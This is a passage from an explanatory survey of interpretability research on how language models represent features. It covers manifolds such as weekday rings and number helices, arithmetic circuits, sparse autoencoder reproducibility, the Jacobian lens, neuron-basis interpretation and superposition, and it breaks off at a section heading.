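Circles are one kind of feature manifold, a curve or surface on which the activations for a feature's values lie. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a general definition that treats a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between each pair. Years form an interval, hues form a circle, and categories can form a tree. An activation is still a sum of unit vectors scaled by each feature's strength, but a feature's vector depends on its value instead of being fixed.

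Their main hypothesis is that each value of a feature has its own vector v, and that nearby values have nearby vectors. Together, these vectors form the feature's manifold. The manifold therefore has the same topology as the feature, so an interval gives a curve with two ends, a circle gives a closed loop, and seven separate values give seven separate points. The theory therefore applies to weekdays whether or not they form a continuous ring.

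If we also assume that the cosine similarity between the representations of two nearby values depends only on how far apart the values are, the theory implies that distance along the manifold is proportional to distance in the feature itself. Straight-line distance lacks this property because it cuts across the manifold's bends.

In practice, manifolds bend through more dimensions than their topology requires. Modell and colleagues found that the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 lie in almost perfect order along a curve that winds through three dimensions. The weekday and month rings in Mistral 7B also bend into a third dimension, which a two-dimensional plot doesn't show.

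One possible reason models use curved representations is that later layers can then compute more functions of a quantity with a single weighted sum. If an activation contains only a quantity z between 0 and 1, a weighted sum can rise or fall with z. If it contains both z and z², the sum z − z² is largest at z = 0.5, so a neuron can respond to values in the middle. Adding z³ and higher powers makes more functions available but requires more dimensions.

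### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have an order, like years, but they also have repeating properties such as their last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both kinds of structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation at a number a as a fixed linear map applied to the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

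This helix combines one line with four circles, whereas an ordinary helix, like a spring, has only one circle. The list has nine entries, but the sine for T = 2 is zero at every whole number, so the points for whole numbers span at most eight dimensions.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they gave it an addition problem and replaced the activation at the first number with the activation the formula predicts for a different number. They then measured how much the score for the new correct answer rose. The figures below are for the best layer in each case.

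| What they patched in | Rise in the answer's score |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The first nine principal components | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix did better than nine principal components, although those capture as much of the variance as any nine dimensions can. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. Most of the helix's effect comes from its circles. But the helix did worse than the principal components on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving equations like x − a = 0, so the model probably represents something else about numbers that these tasks require.

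Circles make addition simple, because adding numbers means adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, the number 8 is at 288° and 5 is at 180°. These add up to 468°, which is the same as 108°, the position of 3. On the circle with period 100, 8 is at 28.8° and 5 is at 18°, which add up to 46.8°, the position of 13.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in this way. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The evidence for each stage is good, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles. The helix for the sum also explained less of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour than of GPT-J's.

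### Counting characters

Some texts, such as old emails, have a fixed line width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, higher than any of the scores for places and dates. But the average layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve. The first six principal components accounted for 95% of the variance of these averages. If the averages lay on a straight line, one component would account for all of it, and if they were all equally far from one another, six would account for only 4%. A linear probe can therefore be nearly perfect even when the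 feature curves through six dimensions, so the probes for latitude and birth year don't rule out such curves.

Ten features from a learned dictionary each cover part of the curve, and their ranges overlap. For example, one responds to counts of about 35 to 55, and another responds to counts of about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them.

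The model also uses this subspace. Removing it from an early layer worsened the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. In one prompt that stopped 42 characters into a line, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activation's position in the six dimensions with the average position for other character counts, which changed whether the model ended the line.

The curve helps the model compare the character count with the line width. Attention heads compare vectors by their dot product. If both quantities lay on lines, the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking where the two matched. On a curve, the vectors for different counts point in different directions, so the product can peak at a match. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the peak comes when a certain number of characters remain. Several heads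 with different offsets together give a precise estimate of how many remain.

### The night sky

A curve is intrinsically one-dimensional, however many dimensions it bends through. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a two-dimensional surface, the sphere on which stars appear to lie when seen from Earth. They gave seven open models, with 32 to 235 billion parameters, 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", where X was one of 188 objects: 85 bright stars, the 88 constellations and 15 others, such as galaxies.

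A linear regression on the first eight principal components, fitted to the other 187 objects, predicted each object's position on a unit sphere in three dimensions. In six of the models, the best R² was between 0.65 and 0.85, and the median error was between 12° and 21°. A typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°, so the map is coarse. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, which nevertheless gave the positions of over 70% of the objects to within 1° when asked for them directly.

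The distances between activations showed no sign of a jump where longitude goes from 360° to 0°. A flat star chart has an edge there, although it could produce some of the same correlations. An object's distance from the centre of the sphere did not track its real distance from Earth.

Leaving out one object is a lenient test, because Orion, the constellation containing Betelgeuse, stays in the data when Betelgeuse is left out. A model with separate directions for regions of the sky might pass, although eight components leave little room for many such directions. Leaving out a whole region would be a stricter test. The sphere almost disappeared from the first eight components when the prompts were about other things, such as an object's age, so it may partly reflect which neighbours the model is about to name. Berdnikov and Liokumovich ran no interventions, so we don't know whether the models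 use the sphere.

### A ring or seven points

Researchers who draw a smooth curve through a few average activations are interpolating between them. The curve for weekdays goes through only seven averages, and researchers disagree about whether the points in between represent anything in the model.

Engels and colleagues reported some evidence that the ring of weekday activations in Mistral 7B could represent time continuously. The activation for "very early on Tuesday" was shifted slightly towards Monday, and the one for "very late on Tuesday" towards Wednesday.

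Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found stronger evidence in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less strongly with distances along the output curve, at 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months.

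They then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or along a straight line. The model's answer changed smoothly through the days in between when the activation followed the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days when it followed the straight line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the outputs from curved paths stayed on average 2.8 times closer to the output curve than those from straight paths.

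Part of this result follows from how the paths are built. A curve from Tuesday to Friday passes through or very near the averages for Wednesday and Thursday, so the days would come in order even if the model had only seven separate states. The output curve is an interpolation, so closeness to it doesn't show that the model produces such outputs without intervention.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested the gaps directly, mainly in the same model. They steered around the ring at layer 2 in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and measured the effect near the end of the network. Equal steps changed the output little near each day and much more between days. A map of the model's sensitivity to small changes had seven minima, one at each day, which extended outwards from the ring like spokes. The same pattern appeared in Mistral 7B and GPT-2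 XL, although in GPT-2 XL it depended more on the direction of the change.

They then looked for inputs that might fill the gaps between days on the ring. In prompts that combined 22 clock times with the seven days, the time shifted an activation around the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between clock times lay outside the plane of the ring. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). An equally large step along a direction outside the plane moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the small shifts that Engels and colleagues saw are real, but the model doesn't seem to use them to predict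 the time.

Sentences that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps between the days either. Most activations stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the days. As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved 21–27% closer to the centre.

Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. The activations for these weekdays spread into the gaps between days on the ring. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This removes any shift that the earlier text causes equally for all days, but would preserve a rotation around the ring. After the subtraction, the activations formed seven clusters, and the typical scatter within a day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius.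 Natural text therefore shifts the whole ring without placing days in its gaps.

The smooth results at layer 28 are compatible with this, because the score for each day is nearly a linear function of the activation that close to the output. Suppose that moving from Tuesday to Wednesday steadily lowers the difference between their scores from 4 to −4. At differences of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, Tuesday's share of their combined probability is 98%, 88%, 50%, 12% and 2%. The share can change this smoothly without any part of the model representing a day between Tuesday and Wednesday. After a change at layer 2, however, many layers of processing can amplify some differences and suppress others. Gupta and colleagues found that the contrast between days and gaps grew from layer to layer, and that steering at layer 2 gave steps even with the prompts that Wurgaft and colleagues had used.

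Together, these tests are good evidence for seven states arranged in a circle. The sensitivity evidence is the weakest, because researchers don't fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others. The weekday names among the possible next words also account for much of the pattern, but not all of it. None of this affects the finding that the days take up at least two dimensions. It also doesn't show whether continuous features such as colour are represented in the same way, since weekdays have only seven values.

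### Circles that the computation bypasses

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not rotate halfway around a circle of months, as a model that has such a circle could.

They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to locate the month, the number to add and the answer at the last token of each prompt. Just before the MLP in layer 18, patching could change the starting month in the calculation almost every time. Just after the MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, and they could patch the answer instead. Weekdays, hours and ordinary sums showed a similar pattern. The circle of months was visible at the word "August" in every layer tested, but at the last token, a circle for the answer didn't reliably appear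 until layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition.

Patching between tasks gives the most direct evidence. When the researchers copied the relevant subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from "six months after August" into a sum, the model usually answered 14, or sometimes 114. The patches also distinguished 3 from 15, although both stand for March. Patching from questions that the model got wrong still produced the correct sum 63% of the time (for example, 30 for "twenty months after October"), so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

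The addition itself uses the circles for numbers, which have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 7 or 12. Directions fitted to ordinary sums could steer answers about months, weekdays and hours, but only when the researchers made the change ten times larger than normal. The addition depends mostly on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP only cut it to 86%.

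These results don't contradict the patching by Engels and colleagues. Moving "August" to another point on the circle changes which month the later layers use, so the answer would change if the model rotated the circle and also if it looked up the month's number. The experiment shows that the model reads the month from the circle, but not that it calculates with the circle. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that add time, and they did not work out how the model converts 14 to February. The circle that appears in later layers could play a part in that step.

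A circle can also form simply because of which words occur together in text, so its presence alone says little about its use.

### Training a model to use a helix

Another way to test whether a shape is useful is to give it to a model that is still learning. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, trained small language models from scratch on web text in which addition problems made up 2% of the tokens. Between 5% and 40% of the way through training, they added a penalty that pulled the activations for the numbers 0 to 999 towards a helix. The penalty is

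1 − CKA

where CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares the dot products between all pairs of numbers in the model with those in the target helix. It equals 1 if the two shapes match after shifting, rotating and uniformly rescaling them.

In a model with 53 million parameters, the helix raised accuracy on new addition problems from 18% to 70%, averaged over the course of training. The models with and without the helix each used their own best learning rate, and the worst of eight runs with the helix beat the best run without it. A helix with the numbers shuffled gave no benefit, so the gain came from the arrangement of the numbers. With four times as much training data, the average was 85% with the helix and 69% without it. The helix mainly makes the model learn sooner. It also helped in larger models, up to 1.07 billion parameters.

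The helix probably helps by giving the models information about digits. The models received each number as a single token, so they had to learn that 47 is four tens and seven units. Giving them a separate token for each digit sped up learning about as much as the best helix did, and adding the helix then helped little. A target with one circle per digit worked almost as well, with an average accuracy of 85% compared with 88%. Some representation of place value therefore helps with addition, and the helix is one of several that work.

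The shape also has to suit the calculation. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned an early checkpoint of the open model OLMo-2-7B on addition, subtraction and multiplication together. The helix raised accuracy by 13 points on addition and 19 on subtraction, which are both rotations on its circles, but lowered it by 12 on multiplication.

When Hong and colleagues imposed a helix for the sum on the token that predicts the answer, average accuracy fell from 64% to 32%. This result is harder to reconcile with the account of GPT-J, in which the model builds such a helix at the last token. Hong and colleagues may have imposed the helix in the wrong layers, or small models may add differently.

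They also fine-tuned models with simple shapes for 36 kinds of concept, including circles for cycles, lines for ordered lists and trees for categories. Among the shapes that didn't already contain the answers, only those for numbers and months gave a robust improvement.

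## Finding feature directions without labels

Researchers chose most of the features above before studying them, often because they expected a simple shape. Studies of chosen features can't show what share of all features are one-dimensional, because that would take a list of a model's features, or at least a fair sample. Some methods try to produce such a list without labels. They look for directions that reconstruct the activations, trace how activations affect later output, or read off the directions that single neurons write. All of these methods return single directions even when a feature has more than one dimension, so counting their results can't show what share of features are one-dimensional.

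### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations from one place in a model. Its dictionary has many entries, usually far more than the activation has dimensions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write its two steps as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder first takes the dot product of the activation h with each row of W_enc and adds a constant to each result. The function σ then sets the negative results and most of the positive ones to zero. In a common design called TopK, σ keeps only the k largest. The output is z, a long list of strengths, only a few of which are above zero. The decoder then multiplies each strength by its direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds up these vectors and a constant vector to get ĥ, the reconstruction of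 h.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + αL(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is an optional penalty that keeps the strengths sparse, and α sets the penalty's weight.

Sparsity helps when directions overlap. In the earlier example, the activation 5v₁ = (3, 4, 0) had dot products of 5 with v₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and 2.4 with v₃ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Using both dot products as strengths gives the reconstruction (3, 5.44, 1.92), with a squared error of 5.76. Keeping only the larger one gives (3, 4, 0), with no error.

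Each dictionary entry has one strength and one fixed direction, so it can contribute only points on a half-line, not a plane or a curve. Since strengths can't be negative, even a feature with two opposite ends, such as sentiment, may need two entries. A circle needs several, which is why Engels and colleagues had to cluster dictionary directions to find the circle of weekdays. The share of entries that are one-dimensional would be 100% for any activations, including random ones.

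In October 2023, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. In 2024, it applied the method to Claude Sonnet, then its mid-sized model. According to the newsletter post *i am the golden gate bridge*, this yielded millions of concepts, many of them active across languages and types of input. Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would eventually find every feature in a model.

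### Different runs give different dictionaries

That hope assumes there is one correct list to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this assumption by training sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries of two dictionaries to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted an entry as shared if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by decoder directions both gave it the same partner, with cosines of at least 0.7.

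For one MLP in Pythia 160M, two dictionaries with about 32,000 entries each shared 42% of their entries. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with 131,000 entries shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in no other run. Many of these had clear meanings, so any single run probably misses features that a person could understand. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

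Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 30%, because they matched only decoder directions and used a smaller dictionary. Most entries reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable entries damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

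The unstable entries matter more for the question of dimension. Individually they did not reappear, but those from different runs lay in much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs often produce different axes for the same region. In a plane, for example, three directions at 0°, 120° and 240° can produce any point with at most two of them active at a time, and so can three directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. But no direction in the first set has a cosine above 0.5 with any in the second, so a comparison with a threshold of 0.7 would find no matches.

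A two-dimensional feature could therefore appear in a dictionary as a few unstable entries, but it would be hard to recognize. The unstable entries occupied 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. In a residual stream with 768 dimensions, the unstable entries would occupy roughly 450 to 500, so the result does not pick out a small subspace. Many of the unstable entries also responded to word fragments or punctuation.

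A dictionary entry that is stable, meaning it recurs across training runs, is not necessarily a one-dimensional feature either. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim and Dasari, 2026) reports that entries with many close neighbours in the dictionary are more likely to be stable than isolated ones. A two-dimensional feature shaped like a circle could produce this pattern. Suppose one run places eight directions evenly around the circle, 45° apart. If a second run does the same but starts at a different angle, each of the first run's directions still has a counterpart within 22.5° (a cosine of at least 0.92), so the circle would be counted as eight stable features.

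*Aligned Training* (2026) attributes some of the disagreement between runs to the encoder and decoder being free to vary independently during training, and reports that a change to training makes two runs agree more. A clear meaning doesn't show that a dictionary entry is real, because earlier work got plausible automatic explanations even for dictionaries trained on transformers with random weights, as Gerasimov and colleagues point out.

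The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. An entry in a small dictionary often splits into several more specific ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. In a related problem, absorption, a specific entry stops a general one from activating. Paulo and Belrose give the example of an entry for words that start with L, which may stay inactive on "lion" if "lion" has its own entry. The number of features therefore depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses, and so would any percentage calculated from that number.

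Finally, the reconstruction is not exact, and the remainder may contain features too. The loss is an average of squared errors, so an entry for a rare or faint feature reduces it very little, and training favours common features with large effects on the activation. Even if researchers worked out the true dimension of every feature in a dictionary, the result might not hold for the features the dictionary leaves out.

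### The theory of atomic features

Dictionaries could disagree in these ways even if there were one correct list. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M, with non-negative strengths. They also assume that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. They call the features on this list atomic.

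Their first theorem is that such a dictionary is unique if the inputs include every combination of K features at sufficiently varied strengths. No other dictionary that meets the same conditions can describe all the activations exactly with fewer active features per input. A smaller one must use at least twice as many active features for some input. One of the same size that uses no more active features than the original differs only in the order of its entries.

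Peng and colleagues explain the idea with the example of a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day. A single word, "sidewalktree", would describe that scene efficiently. But to describe a tree alone, the person would need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". If the person has to describe enough different scenes, separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better.

The theorem was verified in the proof-checking language Lean, but it does not show that language models have atomic features. The paper acknowledges that the theorem's conclusion is so strong that it could be counted as evidence against the assumption.

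The theorem also assumes that each feature is one-dimensional. If the seven weekdays were seven entries in one plane, any three could cancel out with suitable positive or negative weights, which is inconsistent with the theory if two features can be active at once. Two entries in the plane are allowed, but without negative strengths their combinations cover only the wedge between them. Peng and colleagues suggest instead that features with unrelated directions can form a curve if they tend to be active together, and they show small sets of entries that trace out dates and colours. This explanation fits the weekdays in Mistral 7B less well, because patching a single plane there had almost the full effect.

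The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every atomic feature. It guarantees that a dictionary with m entries approximately recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the feature is active, T(m) is the sum of these probabilities for all features except the m most common, and C is a constant. So a larger dictionary should recover more features, starting with the most common. This requires that training get reasonably close to the lowest possible error, that the number of active entries be right, and that no feature in the data always accompany another. The guarantee is weak. If the probability of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², a dictionary with 10,000 entries is guaranteed to recover only about the 100 most common features, up to a constant factor. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many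 more.

The theory predicts that many features in a small dictionary will persist in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets. A large enough dictionary should contain both general features and their specific versions, so a general feature that disappears through splitting should eventually return as dictionaries grow.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn each text into one vector. They used 90 million texts and dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 entries. In the 4,096-entry dictionaries, 72.6% of the directions for the first model and 69.4% for the second had a match in all five larger dictionaries, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. When they compared entries by when they were active instead of by direction,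 the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

This is good evidence that small dictionaries find something reproducible. But it involves only about 2,900 directions, equal to 2% of the entries in the largest dictionary. It is therefore compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries overlap less between seeds, if the additional entries are mostly rare features that no run recovers reliably. A circle covered by many directions could also pass the test.

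For the second prediction, they trained dictionaries with 16,384 entries on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia data and one with no Wikipedia data. Each pair of dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal components, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%. This makes it less likely that the overlap only reflects similar data, but principal components are a weak baseline because they have to be orthogonal and a small change in the data can rotate those with similar variances. A comparison with the centres of clusters of similar texts would be a harder test, because those centres could recur across datasets even if there were no atomic features.

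The third prediction is about splitting, and a small example shows the proposed mechanism. Suppose the feature directions are (1, 0, 0) for "pet", (0, 1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0, 1) for "cat". A text about dogs then has the activation (1, 1, 0), and a text about cats has (1, 0, 1).

- With one entry, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little "dog" and "cat", and it is active for both texts.
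- With two entries, the best directions are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". They reproduce both texts exactly with one active entry each, but no entry is now active for all pets.
- With three entries, the dictionary can separate "pet", "dog" and "cat". This pays off when the strengths vary independently. For (2, 1, 0), for instance, "pet plus dog" alone leaves a squared error of 0.5.

Peng and colleagues call the mixed directions molecules. They found the same sequence for words that start with "a" in gemini-embedding-2. The table shows how often the best entry for "a" was active on words with four different beginnings.

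| Entries in the dictionary | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general feature split and later returned, as predicted. But the larger dictionaries were also allowed more active entries per text, up to 128 rather than 32. When the smaller dictionaries were allowed 128 too, the feature no longer split. Splitting may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active entries rather than from dictionary size.

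Molecules would also explain why dictionaries contain clusters of similar directions. For example, "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat" have a cosine of 0.5, although "dog" and "cat" are perpendicular. For entries that detect words starting with "a" plus a second letter, the median cosine fell from 0.144 in a dictionary with about 32,000 entries to 0.008 in the largest dictionary. So a cluster of similar directions is not enough to identify a circle or another multi-dimensional feature.

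Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the residual stream, since an embedding model's output may have a different structure. Success there would support the existence of reproducible directions, but it would not show how many features need more than one direction, because the theory does not allow for such features.

### Directions that affect later words

A sparse autoencoder looks only at the activations, so it may find directions that the rest of the model ignores. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, starts from the model's output instead. Its method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to an activation changes the activations at the last layer, for the same token and all later ones. The result for one prompt is a matrix of derivatives, and the researchers average it over many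 positions in 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final activations into word scores gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The vector for "spider", for example, is the direction that most increases the model's tendency to say "spider", now or later, on average across contexts. Because the method averages over contexts, it misses a direction if moving along it raises a word's score in half of them and lowers it equally in the other half.

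The directions strongly affect Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8. The vector for "spider" is active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's values for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

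Usually no more than 25 J-lens vectors are strongly active at once. The part of an activation that these vectors can reconstruct never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, but it had a disproportionately large effect. For 90 questions, the researchers also used average activations to compute a direction for each hidden step, then split each direction into a part that J-lens vectors could reconstruct and a remainder. The first part typically held only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% when they swapped the remainder. Most of a direction found by averaging may therefore contribute little to its effect on the answer.

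The character-counting task, for which Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curve, shows that a model can use a feature without representing it along the J-lens directions. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with a fixed line width, no numbers appeared in the J-lens readings, and swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

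When the researchers swapped one concept for another across several kinds of question, the swaps also worked least well for number words and best for countries. One explanation they offer is that the model's working representation of small numbers doesn't line up with the vectors for number words. That would make sense if the model represents numbers as a helix, as other models do.

The J-lens defines one vector per token, so concepts that take several tokens have none in the basic method. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which fits separate matrices to different clusters of activations and combines them into one linear map per layer. Each word therefore still gets one direction. The method can show that a single direction is enough to change an answer in many cases, but not what share of features are like this, because it covers only concepts with a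 word and leaves at least 90% of the variance unexamined. The vectors for related words, such as the seven days of the week, could also lie in a common plane.

### Directions that single neurons write

The model's own weights also contain a ready-made list of directions. An MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, put it. The output of an MLP with n neurons is therefore

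a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

plus a constant in some models, where each a is a neuron's activation and each w is its output direction. This has the same form as a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, but it is exact and needs no extra training.

Researchers had mostly given up on interpreting individual neurons because a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. In their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

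Researchers at the company Goodfire reached a similar view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, since a neuron can add its direction or subtract it. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

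In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then tested how much the weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, which supports describing a neuron by its strong activations, at least in this model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply from November 2026, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai applied the same limit on the increase in loss to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold, so a researcher has more active neurons to explain for each token in the larger models.

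Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. Neuron outputs don't account for everything in the residual stream, which also receives the embeddings and the output of attention heads. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons.

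A neuron with a single role also doesn't necessarily correspond to a one-dimensional feature. Suppose one neuron's activation is the cosine of an angle, another's is the sine, and they write along perpendicular vectors of equal length. As the angle varies, their combined output traces a circle, so the feature has two dimensions even though each neuron has a describable role and writes along a single line. Something similar may happen among the 28 neurons that matter most for addition in Llama 3.1 8B. To measure a feature's dimension from neurons, researchers would have to vary the feature's value, collect every neuron that responds, and count the dimensions that their summed output spans.

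## How many small subspaces fit in one activation space

In Mistral 7B, the day of the week takes up about two of an activation's 4,096 dimensions, and many other features seem to need only one. Yet activations vary along nearly all of their dimensions. Both findings can be true if different features use different subspaces, because enough small subspaces will fill a large space. If the subspaces overlap slightly, a model may hold more of them than could all be perpendicular. How many it can hold depends mainly on how many features are active at once.

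### How much of the space activations fill

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured this with the effective rank. They collected 10 million activations of each type, subtracted the mean, and computed the singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, which are proportional to the standard deviations of the activations along their principal components. Dividing each singular value by the total gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. Then

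effective rank = exp(−p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂ − …)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 2.6, even though the first component accounts for 94% of the variance. Weak dimensions therefore count for more in the effective rank than in the variance.

In Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations also have 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank was about 90% of the maximum (roughly 3,700 dimensions) for the residual stream and for MLP outputs, but only about 60% (roughly 2,500) for attention layer outputs. GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 showed the same contrast. Wang and colleagues traced much of it to the matrix that maps the attention heads' results into the residual stream, because this matrix shrinks some directions much more than others.

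The model also depends on most of these dimensions. Setting a middle layer's activations to zero makes its predictions much worse. For the attention output, restoring the strongest 39.1% of dimensions undid 99% of the damage, but the residual stream needed 96.9% of its dimensions for the same recovery. The plane of weekdays would be two dimensions among nearly 4,000 that matter for predicting ordinary text.

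A high effective rank doesn't show that features overlap, so the case for overlap depends on other arguments. A model with 4,096 features, each with its own perpendicular direction, could have an effective rank of 100%, and so could random noise.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096. A standard probability argument shows that 4,096 dimensions can hold at least about 28,000 directions whose cosines with one another all lie between −0.1 and 0.1. If the cosines can be as large as 0.2 in either direction, this lower bound rises above 10¹⁷.

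Superposition relies on this extra room. If two feature directions have a cosine of 0.016, one feature active at strength 1 changes the other's reading by only 0.016, but the errors from many active features can add up.

The evidence that language models use superposition is mostly indirect. It comes mainly from sparse autoencoders, which find more interpretable directions than the activations have dimensions. Some researchers doubt that MLP neurons are in superposition at all.

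### A theorem about capacity

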